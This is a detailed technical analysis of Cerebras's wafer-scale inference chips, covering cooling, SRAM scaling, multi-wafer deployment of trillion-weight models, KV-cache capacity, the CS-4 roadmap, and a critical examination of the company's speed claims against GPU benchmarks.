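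Cerebras cools the wafer with water that runs through fine channels in a copper plate. The founders write in the prospectus that nobody knew how to keep the coolant from getting warm before it reached the other side. Much of the solution was to pump more water. The CS-3 takes around 100 litres per minute, almost three times as much per kilowatt as the design for Nvidia's GB200 racks. At that rate, the water warms by less than 4 °C, compared with nearly 10 °C at Nvidia's rate. The water also has to start colder, at about 21 °C, while Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45 °C and can often do without chillers. Cerebras's site in Oklahoma has a 6,000-ton chiller plant to cool the water.

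Heat also causes a mechanical problem, because the circuit board under the wafer expands more than the silicon. With typical materials, a rise of 50 °C would stretch a board of this width by about 0.13 millimetres more than the wafer, nearly eight times the mismatch under a GPU die 28 millimetres wide. A rigid joint of that size could crack the silicon. Cerebras puts a flexible connector that carries power and signals between the wafer and the board, so the two can shift against each other. On the wafer's other face, it presses the polished copper plate against the silicon without bonding it, so the plate can slide.

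### The WSE-3 next to a B200

The finished chip has 4 trillion transistors and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Cerebras spreads that memory among the 900,000 active cores, about 49 kilobytes each. Each core can read its own share at about 23 gigabytes per second, which is slow next to a GPU's HBM, but all the cores reading at once reach a total of 21 petabytes per second.

Cerebras's "58 times larger" figure compares its chip with only one of the B200's two dies, so the table uses the whole B200 package. The last column divides each ratio by 29, the ratio of silicon area, to separate the effect of size from that of design.

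| | WSE-3 | B200 package | Ratio | Ratio per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 29 | 1 |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion | 19 | 0.7 |
| On-chip SRAM | 44 GB | about 0.18 GB | 250 | 8.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s (SRAM) | 8 TB/s (HBM) | 2,625 | 91 |
| Main memory | 44 GB (SRAM) | roughly 180 GB (HBM) | 0.24 | 0.008 |

Most of the bandwidth advantage comes from using SRAM. A piece of the WSE-3 with the same area as the B200's silicon would have 91 times the bandwidth of the B200's HBM, but it would hold only about 1.5 gigabytes. Groq, whose chips also keep models in SRAM, fits about 500 megabytes on each. A large model would need hundreds of such chips, constantly passing messages to each other. The wafer connects 44 gigabytes of SRAM through one on-chip network.

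Computing power is the wafer's weaker side. Its advertised peak of 125 quadrillion operations per second assumes that it can skip seven of every eight multiplications. Xie and colleagues put the speed without skipping at 15.6 quadrillion. A single B300, a later version of the B200, reaches 13.5 quadrillion. The comparison favors the GPU, because its figure is for four-bit numbers and the wafer's is for eight or sixteen bits, but the gap is still much smaller than the difference in size suggests. Without skipping, the wafer does only about 0.74 operations for each byte it reads, so computing power would limit its speed before bandwidth did when decoding a model with two-byte weights, even for a single user.

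### Why later wafers won't hold much more

Cerebras's first wafer, made on a 16-nanometre process, held 18 gigabytes of SRAM, and its second, at 7 nanometres, held 40. The third, at 5 nanometres, added only 4 more, although Xie and colleagues estimate that it had about half again as many logic transistors. An SRAM cell on TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process is no smaller than at 5 nanometres, and they expect little improvement from later processes.

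An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, four of which form two small circuits that keep each other in the same state. The two circuits have to match closely, or the cell may lose its bit. Random differences between transistors matter more as the transistors shrink, and with 352 billion cells on the wafer, even very rare mismatches add up. Designers had already made the cell's transistors about as small as each process allows. Newer processes have packed logic more tightly partly by simplifying its layout, but SRAM's layout had little left to simplify.

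GPU makers can add memory by placing more or taller stacks of HBM beside the chip. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, 6.5 times the wafer's capacity. Cerebras has no room beside its chip, and SRAM already takes up about half the wafer. More SRAM would mean fewer cores, and even a wafer made entirely of SRAM would hold only about 88 gigabytes. The CS-4 therefore keeps the 5-nanometre wafer and its 44 gigabytes.

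The remaining direction to expand is upward, and Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on the wafer for the CS-6, two generations after the CS-4. DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor, so it's much denser than SRAM but slower. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) suggests that Cerebras may then reduce the SRAM to make room for more computing circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) raises the possibility that Cerebras could use less silicon per system and so make more systems.

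Slower memory might reduce Cerebras's speed only slightly. In the Llama 70B example, the wafer spends under 2% of its time reading weights, so memory with a tenth of the bandwidth would lengthen the time per token by only about 15%. Manufacturing is the bigger concern. Factories already bond wafers together, but they normally cut them into small chips afterward and can discard the bad ones. Xie and colleagues question whether Cerebras can bond two wafers that have to stay whole, given the stresses from heat and from the bonding itself. Power now enters through one face of the wafer and heat leaves through the other, so the DRAM would have to sit in the path of one of them.

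Companies with smaller chips can stack memory too. d-Matrix, a chip start-up, puts DRAM beneath the computing circuits of its Raptor chip (Knight, 2026, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*). Tom's Hardware reports that Raptor has a bandwidth of 100 terabytes per second per card, a small fraction of the wafer's but 12 times that of a B200. Xie and colleagues expect Nvidia to stack extra SRAM on a later version of Groq's chip. Such designs could narrow the wafer's lead in bandwidth considerably, though messages between chips would still delay a large model.

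## How does a model larger than one wafer run?

Cerebras can run a large model by spreading it over dozens of wafers. One WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which can hold about 22 billion weights at two bytes each, while the largest models have trillions, hence the common objection that Cerebras can serve only small models. The harder limit is how many requests the wafers can handle at once, because the requests' KV caches share the SRAM with the weights.

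The objection had some support when Cerebras went public. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues noted that the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public cloud was GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI's fast coding model on Cerebras, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was a small model trained to imitate a much larger one. But within a week of the IPO, Cerebras was running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-weight model from Beijing's Moonshot AI, for business customers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens per second (VentureBeat, 2026). The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* reports that OpenAI put a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its frontier models, on Cerebras hardware in August.

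### Fifty-nine wafers for Kimi K3

Cerebras published a worked example in October, using Moonshot's larger Kimi K3. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, rounds the model up to 3 trillion weights and stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte:

3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes

1.5 terabytes ÷ 93 layers ≈ 16 gigabytes per layer

Each layer has a part called attention, which draws on the earlier tokens of the text. In 24 of K3's layers, attention uses every earlier token, so these full-attention layers need a KV cache that grows with the text. The other 69 use linear attention, which condenses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary.

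Chieng puts two linear-attention layers on each wafer, where they occupy 32 gigabytes. Each full-attention layer has its own wafer, which leaves the remaining SRAM free for its cache. The linear-attention layers need 35 wafers and the full-attention layers need 24, or 59 in total.

The rounding makes little difference. Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* names several parts, including attention, that Moonshot doesn't compress to 4 bits. Counting those at two bytes per weight brings the model to roughly 1.6 terabytes, or about 17 gigabytes per layer, which still fits.

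The order of the layers is a bigger complication. K3 repeats a pattern of three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer. If each wafer held only consecutive layers, every group of three linear layers would need two wafers, and the model would need 70 wafers in total. To use only 59, Cerebras would have to put linear layers from different groups on the same wafer, so each token would pass through some wafers twice.

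Chieng describes a pipeline with layers 1 and 2 on the first wafer and layers 3 and 4 on the second, so a full-attention layer shares a wafer with a linear one. Continuing this pattern would take only 47 wafers but leave 12 gigabytes for each full-attention layer's cache instead of 28.

### The pipeline

The weights stay on their wafers because moving them would take too long. A CS-3's external links carry 150 gigabytes per second, so loading a single 16-gigabyte layer would take more than a tenth of a second, and every token has to go through all 93 layers.

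Only the activations, the numbers that represent the current token, pass from wafer to wafer. In K3 they form a list of 7,168 numbers, about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. K3's layers also use summaries from earlier parts of the model, so a wafer may have to pass on up to nine such lists, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the team behind SGLang, which runs models on GPUs. Even nine lists would take less than a microsecond to send.

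Chieng estimates that each hop between wafers takes roughly 2 microseconds. A token passes through 59 wafers, some of them twice, so it makes about 70 hops, which take 140 microseconds in total. That is 14% of the time per token at 1,000 tokens per second and 28% at 2,000, the speeds Chieng gives for models of this size. At the CS-3's 5 microseconds per hop, the total would be 350 microseconds.

Since a request occupies only one wafer at a time, Cerebras fills the others with different requests, as on an assembly line. While the third wafer works on request A, the second works on request B and the first on request C. Each stage can also process a micro-batch, a small group of requests, so

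requests in progress ≈ number of stages × micro-batch size

If each wafer were one stage, 59 requests would be enough to keep every wafer busy. Chieng says Cerebras uses many more, smaller stages in production, which take more requests to fill.

Xie and colleagues are only partly right to object that this defeats the purpose of the wafer, which is to run very fast with small batches. Each stage still works on a small batch, and a user's answer needn't slow down much. But keeping the pipeline full takes more memory, because Cerebras needs many requests in progress and has to hold all their KV caches in SRAM at the same time.

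### How many requests fit

K3's published configuration gives the size of the cache. For each token, a full-attention layer stores 576 numbers. SGLang's figure of about 27 kilobytes per token for all 24 layers, at two bytes per number, agrees with this. Chieng assumes one byte per number and an average request of 256,000 tokens, including the prompt and the answer so far. On each full-attention wafer, one such request takes up

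256,000 × 576 bytes ≈ 147 megabytes

The layer's weights leave 44 − 16 = 28 gigabytes free, so the wafer has room for

28 gigabytes ÷ 147 megabytes ≈ 189 requests

Every request needs space on all 24 full-attention wafers, so the whole group of 59 wafers is also limited to 189 requests at once. Longer requests lower that limit proportionally.

| Average length of a request | Cache per full-attention wafer | Requests at once on 59 wafers |
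|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens | 37 MB | 759 |
| 128,000 tokens | 74 MB | 379 |
| 256,000 tokens | 147 MB | 189 |
| 1 million tokens | 576 MB | 48 |

The 47-wafer arrangement would fit fewer than 80 requests of 256,000 tokens, so the extra 12 wafers more than double that number. Linear-attention wafers also have a limit, because SGLang's figures imply that each linear layer keeps about 6.3 megabytes per request, however long the text is. With two layers on a wafer and 12 gigabytes free, each wafer has room for about 950 requests, so this limit matters only if requests average less than about 50,000 tokens.

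Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools to measure how long real requests are. The median was about 96,000 tokens, but the total was some 80 billion, which makes the average about 185,000. Memory use depends on the average, and at that length the 59 wafers could handle about 260 requests. In May, Cerebras was planning its service around an average of 64,000 tokens and capping requests on its public cloud at 128,000. Almost half of the collected requests exceeded that cap. Chieng was much more cautious, using 256,000.

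SemiAnalysis expects customers such as OpenAI to limit context length to save memory, for example by capping GPT-5.6 Sol at 256,000 tokens instead of a million. It also estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, needs about 20 wafers to run at all with a million-token context and about 40 to handle 256 requests at once.

These limits apply to requests in progress, and many more people can have a session open. Someone who is reading an answer or waiting for a program to finish doesn't need space in SRAM. Xie and colleagues report that each CS-3 comes with a server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory for storing caches. At the full speed of the CS-3's links, moving 147 megabytes to or from a wafer takes about a millisecond. That is slow compared with writing a token, but a user returning after a pause would hardly notice it.

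### The same model on GPUs

Together, 59 wafers have 2.6 terabytes of SRAM. Nvidia lists 20 terabytes of GPU memory for one GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. K3's weights would leave about 18.5 terabytes of that free. The cache for a 256,000-token request takes about 4 gigabytes across all 93 layers, so the rack could hold roughly 4,600 such requests. Real systems hold fewer, because GPUs that share the work on a request may each keep a full copy of its cache.

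The gap in memory is even larger for the same money. Xie and colleagues calculate that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five GB300 racks, which have about 95 times as much memory. They conclude that Cerebras is faster but GPUs have higher throughput. The investment firm Activant Capital argues that buyers increasingly want capacity rather than speed, because models and contexts are growing and data-centre operators cut their costs by putting more users on shared hardware.

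But a request in memory still has to wait for its tokens. The GB300 rack reads at most 576 terabytes per second. If each pass reads 4 gigabytes of cache per request and produces one token for it, the rack can produce at most about 145,000 tokens per second across all users. If the 59 wafers gave 189 users 1,000 tokens per second each, they would produce 189,000 tokens per second. Faster answers partly make up for the wafers' smaller memory because each request frees its memory sooner.

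Both totals are optimistic. The GPU figure leaves out the time spent reading weights and communicating, although speculative decoding could raise it. The wafer figure assumes all 189 users get full speed, which would require a lot of arithmetic. Each full-attention layer has 96 heads, and each head compares the new token with all 256,000 earlier ones. At 189,000 tokens per second, this alone would take about two thirds of a WSE-3's peak computing speed, not counting skipped multiplications. At the prices Xie and colleagues use, 59 CS-3 systems cost about as much as 12 GPU racks, so the critics are probably right about total output for the money.

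GPUs can't match that speed, however. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, another program for serving models, says that K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300 GPUs. On 16 GB300 GPUs, a single user got 118 tokens per second, or 370 with speculative decoding. According to vLLM, splitting each layer across GPUs speeds up individual answers but leaves less room for caches, while spreading the experts over many GPUs serves more users but can slow down each user's answers.

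Newer models may shift the balance further toward GPUs. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November with a different kind of attention in the 24 full-attention layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* explains that these layers select at most 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to for each new token. This reduces memory reads and arithmetic on any hardware, but all the earlier tokens have to stay in memory because the model may select them later. A GPU rack could therefore generate many more tokens per second for the requests it holds. The wafers might answer each request faster, but they still couldn't hold more requests at once.

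Cerebras answers its critics mainly by arguing that GPUs lose time communicating. In its account of a talk at the Hot Chips conference in August, Cerebras says the network on one wafer of its newest system carries over 200 times as much data as the links in a rack of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell. That figure compares traffic between tiny neighbouring cores with traffic between whole GPUs, and leaves out traffic inside each GPU. The argument helps explain the wafer's speed, but not how many requests fit in memory. Cerebras says only that its SRAM "already scales economically" to the largest models.

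SemiAnalysis describes a more direct answer to the memory shortage, in which Cerebras could pair its wafers with chips that have HBM. Those chips would store the KV caches and compute attention, while the wafers did the rest. For K3, this would remove the 189-request limit. But each token would have to leave the wafers and return at every full-attention layer, adding about 48 hops. At 2 microseconds per hop, that would add nearly 100 microseconds per token.

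### The CS-4

Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4 on 18 August and said that first shipments would begin that quarter. The CS-4 is a rack with three wafers, each in a removable module that Cerebras calls a backpack. A rack of CS-3 systems held two wafers. Cerebras calls the WSE-3 at its doubled clock speed the WSE-3 Turbo, or WSE-3T.

| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
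| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Peak operations per second, with skipping | 125 quadrillion | 250 quadrillion |
| Data in and out of the wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Time per hop | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds |

Cerebras's table compares one CS-3 wafer with all three wafers in the CS-4, so most of the improvements look sixfold when they are twofold per wafer. A hop between wafers takes 2 microseconds only if they are directly linked. SemiAnalysis puts a hop through network switches at 3 microseconds.

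Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second for one user on GPT-OSS-120B, which it describes as up to 30 times faster than GPUs. That speed is about 2.5 times the 1,735 tokens per second in its prospectus. Doubling the clock speed accounts for at most a factor of two, so better software or different prompts probably explain the rest.

Power estimates differ. SemiAnalysis puts the rack at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) infers about 54 kilowatts per wafer from the doubled power supply.

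On either estimate, the hardware alone seems unlikely to deliver the "up to 10x more throughput per watt" that Cerebras advertises. SemiAnalysis expects at best a slight improvement in performance per watt. Cerebras says in its launch post that the figure comes from internal benchmarks and projections for "the CS-4 solution". That solution may include software improvements, or other companies' chips that handle prefill and free the wafers for decode, but Cerebras doesn't explain the calculation.

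The shorter hops matter most for very large models. Cerebras claims more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 10 trillion weights, a figure it extrapolates from internal tests. If the number of hops grew from K3's in proportion to model size, a model with 10 trillion weights would need about 230 per token. At 5 microseconds each, they would take longer than the millisecond available for each token at 1,000 tokens per second. At 2 microseconds, they would take just under half of it.

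Layer size could be a problem, however. With 93 layers, a 10-trillion-weight model would have about 54 gigabytes per layer, more than a wafer holds. Cerebras would have to split layers across wafers or use models with more layers. SemiAnalysis doubts that the links are fast enough to spread one layer's experts over several wafers, and notes that competitors quote switch delays in nanoseconds.

The CS-4 doesn't reduce the number of wafers a model needs. K3 would take 20 racks, which SemiAnalysis estimates would draw about 2.5 to 2.7 megawatts. The system would still have room for only 189 requests of 256,000 tokens at once, but each could finish in about half the time, so it could serve up to twice as many in an hour.

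### The CS-5 and the next wafer

Cerebras plans to release the CS-5 in 2027 with a new wafer in the same rack design. It hasn't said how much memory the wafer will have. It is targeting up to 10,000 tokens per second for one user on models such as GPT-OSS-120B, and up to 5,000 on models with several trillion weights. At 5,000 tokens per second, each token takes 200 microseconds. K3's 70 hops would take 140 microseconds at the CS-4's delay, so Cerebras will probably need shorter hops, fewer wafers or several tokens per pass.

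Cerebras also aims for 3 million tokens per second per megawatt on the largest models. At 5,000 tokens per second per user, that would mean 600 requests in progress per megawatt. For K3 with 256,000-token requests, the CS-4 has room for about 70 to 75. To reach both targets at once, Cerebras would need much more memory per unit of power, or much shorter requests. It may also expect to reach them in different configurations, since it presents the speed as a maximum.

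Cerebras has given no date for the CS-6, but says its stacked DRAM will make the system needed to run a given model about ten times smaller. K3 would then need about six wafers instead of 59, and its tokens would spend far less time moving between wafers.

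## Where does "up to 15 times faster" come from?

The 15-times figure comes from one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the oldest of five in a chart in Cerebras's prospectus. On the other four, Cerebras was about two to five times faster than GPUs.

### The prospectus charts

Cerebras measured its own speeds on 14 April 2026. It took the GPU speeds from results that the testing firm Artificial Analysis published the same day. All the figures are output speeds, in tokens per second for one user.

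| Model | Cerebras | GPUs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,457 | 164 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 | about 800 to 1,164 | 223 to 262 | 3.0 to 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1,735 | about 800 | just over 2 |

The geometric mean of the five ratios, the usual way to average ratios, is a little under five. Without Llama, the most Cerebras could have claimed was "up to 5 times."

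Llama is the only one of the five that isn't a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses all its weights for every token. This affects speed much more on GPUs than on the wafer. From GPT-OSS-120B to Llama, the GPU speed drops to about a fifth, while Cerebras's rises by 40%. GPU clouds probably also have little reason to keep tuning their software for a model from 2024.

Cerebras was also moving away from Llama by the time investors read the chart. On the date of the prospectus, Xie and colleagues wrote that Cerebras had deprecated Llama 70B on its public cloud, possibly because the model was too expensive to serve.

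Cerebras had used the number well before it made the chart. eWeek's *OpenAI's $10B Cerebras Deal Promises 15x Faster AI Speed* (2026) appeared in January, when OpenAI and Cerebras announced their agreement. In October 2024, Cerebras claimed to run a Llama model of the same size at 2,100 tokens per second, 16 times the speed of the fastest GPU service, which implies about 131 tokens per second for the GPUs. Over the next 18 months, Cerebras became 17% faster on such models and the best GPU service about 25% faster, so the ratio changed little.

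In its prospectus, Cerebras also promises "up to 15 times faster speeds" for the system it plans to build with Amazon Web Services. The two companies had not yet built that system, so nobody could have measured its speed.

Two more charts compare Cerebras with large cloud services, using prompts of 10,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B ran at 62 to 164 tokens per second on Databricks, Azure, Google Vertex and Amazon, and Cerebras was 15 to 40 times as fast. GPT-OSS-120B ran at 241 to 458 tokens per second on Azure, Amazon, Snowflake and Google Vertex, and Cerebras was 3.8 to 7.2 times as fast. The GPU figure of about 800 for the same model in the five-model chart must come from another service, almost twice as fast as the best of these four clouds. On the same day, Cerebras ran GPT-OSS-120B about two to seven times as fast as the GPU services, depending on which one a customer would otherwise have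 used.

### Services, not chips

Artificial Analysis sends prompts over the internet to a provider's service, much as a customer would, and times the tokens that come back. This is useful for a company choosing a service to rent, but it is a poor way to compare chips because the operator's choices affect the speed as much as the hardware does.

Batch size is the most important of those choices. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes a GPU setup that can give each user anywhere from about 25 to 260 tokens per second. Each GPU produces about 5,900 tokens per second across all users at the slow end, but only about 200 at the fast end, so most cloud companies have good reason to stay well away from the fast end. A rival's speed advantage over the same GPUs could therefore vary about tenfold depending on the batch size.

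Speed also depends on numerical precision. In SemiAnalysis's tests of GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights, the fastest result with ordinary GPU software was 256 tokens per second with four-bit numbers and 136 with eight-bit ones. Speed also varies with how many other customers are using the service and which generation of GPU the provider has installed. Customers usually can't see which chip produced an answer, and Amazon and Google make their own AI chips, so some of the cloud figures may not come from GPUs.

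In the caption of another figure, Cerebras attributes "up to 15 times faster" inference to having 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200 package. This blurs two comparisons, because the speed ratio is relative to a rented service on hardware that Cerebras doesn't name.

An older test shows how much the result depends on the choice of rival. In May 2025, Cerebras published Artificial Analysis's speeds for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Cerebras reached 2,522 tokens per second, Nvidia's own Blackwell system 1,038, Amazon 290, Google 125 and Microsoft Azure 54. That made Cerebras 2.4 times faster than Nvidia and 47 times faster than Azure. Cerebras objected that Nvidia had reached its speed only by serving one or two requests at a time, a fair point about what customers can buy. But the Azure figure has the opposite problem, since a provider that slow has probably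 chosen total throughput over the speed of each request.

### How Artificial Analysis measures speed

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis tested each service every three hours with a 10,000-token prompt and published the median result from the last 72 hours. It runs the tests from a Google data centre in the central United States and sends every provider the same prompts, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. It varies the prompts because speculative decoding works better on some kinds of text than on others.

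Providers have an incentive to give a tester special treatment. Artificial Analysis forbids them to detect its requests, send them to reserved hardware or process them in smaller batches than usual. It also runs tests from separate accounts and investigates if the results differ. These checks apply to the GPU figures in the prospectus charts but not to Cerebras's own measurements, and Cerebras doesn't state how busy its machines were when it took them.

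The charts use output speed in a narrow sense. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defines it as the tokens received per second once the first piece of the answer has arrived. The wait before that, called time to first token, covers the network, any queue and prefill. The whole response takes

total time = time to first token + (tokens in the answer ÷ output speed)

A faster wafer mainly shortens the second term. If Cerebras and the fastest Llama cloud in the charts both take half a second to produce the first token, Cerebras's lead depends on the length of the answer.

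| Length of answer | Cerebras | GPU service | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.6 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 3.0 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.9 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 7.3 |
| 10,000 tokens | 4.6 seconds | 61.5 seconds | 13.5 |

Users get most of the 15-fold gain when a model reasons for thousands of tokens, and little of it when they ask a short question. Cerebras has good evidence for the gain on long reasoning. It reported that when GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, Artificial Analysis found that only Cerebras finished the reasoning and delivered the first token of the answer within a second.

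On 3 November 2026, Artificial Analysis changed its definition of output speed to cover the whole request, including the time to first token, so the ratios in the table above are closer to what it would publish today. The headline figure is now an average over prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and over longer tasks in which a model works through several steps with tools. A request that fails because of the provider counts as a speed of zero. Speeds published before and after that date are therefore hard to compare.

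### GPT-OSS-120B, from 2 to 30 times

Cerebras has compared itself with GPUs on GPT-OSS-120B many times, which makes it possible to hold the model constant and watch the baseline change.

When GPT-OSS-120B was released, Cerebras reported 3,045 tokens per second on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, and called that 15 times the speed of the leading GPU cloud. A month later, Cerebras (2025) compared itself with a B200 system that Artificial Analysis had tested directly, and reported three times the speed. In November it compared itself with Baseten, a company that rents out AI models. Baseten had spread the model over eight of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs and used speculative decoding to reach 650 tokens per second. Cerebras' *OpenAI GPT-OSS 120B Benchmarked* (2025) describes that as the fastest GPU result at the time, although the B200 system in Cerebras' September post had reached 900. Cerebras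 may have excluded the B200 system because it was a test machine, whereas Baseten's was a commercial service.

| Date | Cerebras | GPU baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 3,045 | leading GPU cloud on OpenRouter, about 200 | 15 |
| September 2025 | over 2,700 | B200 test system, one request, 900 | 3.0 |
| September 2025 | over 2,700 | B200 test system, ten requests at once, 580 | 4.7 |
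| November 2025 | over 3,000 | Baseten, 650 | 4.6 |
| April 2026 | 1,735 | GPU service in the five-model chart, about 800 | just over 2 |
| April 2026 | 1,735 | four large clouds, 241 to 458 | 3.8 to 7.2 |
| August 2026, on the CS-4 | over 4,400 | unnamed, about 147 | 30 |

The baselines of about 200 and 147 follow from dividing Cerebras's speed by its claimed multiple.

Cerebras's speed dropped by over a third between November and April on the same generation of hardware. The most likely reason is that Artificial Analysis changed its test in March 2026, replacing its prompts with more varied ones and raising the default length from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. Longer prompts mean a larger KV cache to read for every token, and the new texts may have been harder for the drafting model to predict. The same change applied to GPU services, but the best of them got faster.

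In the November post, Cerebras wrote of the chip start-up Groq that a lead of two to three times over GPUs "is quickly lost" because Nvidia brings out new hardware every year. Five months later, Cerebras's own lead over the best GPU service on this model was in that range.

Customers may also get lower speeds than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI said in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, its fast coding model on Cerebras, was running at more than 1,200 tokens per second (quoted in Willison, 2026). Xie and colleagues believe this model has the same architecture as GPT-OSS-120B. If so, OpenAI's users got less than half the speed Cerebras had advertised in 2025. Programmers send long prompts, which would explain some of the difference.

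### 20, 21, 25 and 30 times

Cerebras has published several larger multiples. Some leave out the model or the rival, without which nobody can check them.

The figure of 21 comes from Cerebras's September 2025 post, which compares the CS-3 with Nvidia's B200 on Llama 3 70B, using GPU data from SemiAnalysis. It measures the total time to answer instead of output speed. Total time is the better measure, but the test's short prompt of 1,024 tokens and long answer of 4,096 also suit the wafer. The coding requests that Xie and colleagues collected have much longer prompts, with a median of about 96,000 tokens. Cerebras gives no batch size for the B200. In the same post, Cerebras reports leads of about three times on GPT-OSS-120B and 2.5 times on Llama 4 Maverick, and calls these "a similar inference performance advantage".

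When Cerebras announced new funding in February 2026, it described its chip as "more than 20 times faster than the competition" for both inference and training, but named no model, competitor or test (Cerebras, 2026). *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* (Burke, 2026) recounts a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, said the company's chips handle decode up to 25 times faster than competitors' GPUs. That claim also came without a model or a baseline, but because it is limited to decode, it clearly excludes the wait for the first token.

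Cerebras introduced the figure of 30 with the CS-4 in August and explains it in three ways. In one passage of its press release, it doubles the CS-3's figure of up to 15 times faster than GPUs, because the CS-4 is up to twice as fast as the CS-3. Further down, it cites a comparison on GPT-OSS-120B with "identical prompts". In the launch post on its website, it cites a set of models, with data from Artificial Analysis and internal tests.

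The comparison on GPT-OSS-120B is the easiest to check. If the CS-4 generates 4,400 tokens per second and is 30 times as fast as the GPU system, the GPU system generates about 147. Every GPU service in Cerebras's April charts was faster than that on this model, including the slowest, at 241. Based on the April figures, the CS-4 would be about 18 times as fast as the slowest cloud, 10 times as fast as the fastest of the four and 5.5 times as fast as the GPU service in the five-model chart. The August test may have used harder prompts, but those should have slowed Cerebras too. The Next Web noted at the time that Cerebras hadn't named the GPU systems.

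SemiAnalysis accepts the claim of 30 times faster for different reasons. It expects the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, compared with a realistic 100 and a theoretical 200 on Blackwell GPUs, and jokes that Cerebras might as well have claimed 40 times. This forecast is generous to Cerebras, because SemiAnalysis had published much faster GPU results nine days earlier. Its founder, Dylan Patel, also praised the CS-4 in Cerebras's press release.

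The older claims seem to leave out less. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras video shows AI writing code 75x faster* reports a 75-fold lead on Llama 3.1 405B and names Amazon's cloud as the rival. Cerebras ran at 969 tokens per second, which puts Amazon's service at about 13, so much of the lead comes from how slow Amazon's service was.

### Tests from outside the company

In May 2026, Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras at 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU cloud and 23 times the median, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). Those ratios put the fastest GPU cloud at about 146 tokens per second and the median at about 43. This is better evidence than the prospectus chart, because an outside firm measured both sides on a large and recent model. But Activant Capital mentions in a footnote that the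 test ran on 6 May through a private endpoint, which isn't open to the public. If the machines had few or no other users, Cerebras could have run faster in the test than it would for paying customers.

The MeshRT study is still the closest thing to a comparison of chips, and it reports a lead for Cerebras of 4.5 to 7 times over Nvidia's H200 GPUs.

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX) is the most detailed public test of inference hardware. It runs each system at many batch sizes and plots speed per user against total throughput, so a vendor can't pick one flattering setting. The results don't include Cerebras. Xie and colleagues praise Cerebras's speeds as "literally off the chart" compared with the chips they test, but that isn't a measurement. In August, SemiAnalysis said results for new chips from Google, AMD and Nvidia were coming, but didn't mention Cerebras.

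A ranking can also be of little use for judging Cerebras. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* puts the B200 first with 44,489 tokens per second per GPU, ahead of AMD's MI355X with 38,497. Those figures are totals across all users when each gets a fixed 50 tokens per second, and few people would pay for Cerebras's hardware to get answers at that speed.

The InferenceX results show how fast GPUs can go when speed is the only goal. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, a program that runs all of decode as one continuous job on the GPU to avoid the delay of launching kernels one by one. On GLM-5, with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, TileRT gave one user 340 tokens per second from eight B200 GPUs. The best result with ordinary software was 181, on a much larger Nvidia system. With a 1,000-token prompt, the figures were 494 and 256. TileRT was faster even though it used eight-bit numbers and the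 other software used four-bit ones, which gave TileRT about twice as much data to read.

The tradeoff for this speed is that eight GPUs serve only one request at a time. TileRT also supports only a few models, because its developers have to prepare each one separately. Still, Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it for the fast versions of their models, without having to buy a new kind of chip.

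SemiAnalysis's estimate that the CS-4 will be 20 to 40 times faster than GPUs in general looks too high when compared with TileRT. If the CS-4 reaches 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, it would be 8 to 12 times faster than TileRT on GLM-5. The CS-3, at the 2,000 that SemiAnalysis expects, would be four to six times faster. These ratios are rough because they compare different models. They could also shrink, since TileRT reaches at most a third of the speed that the GPUs' memory bandwidth allows. On dense models such as Llama 70B, SemiAnalysis thinks an eight-GPU server won't match Cerebras's speed, whatever software it runs.

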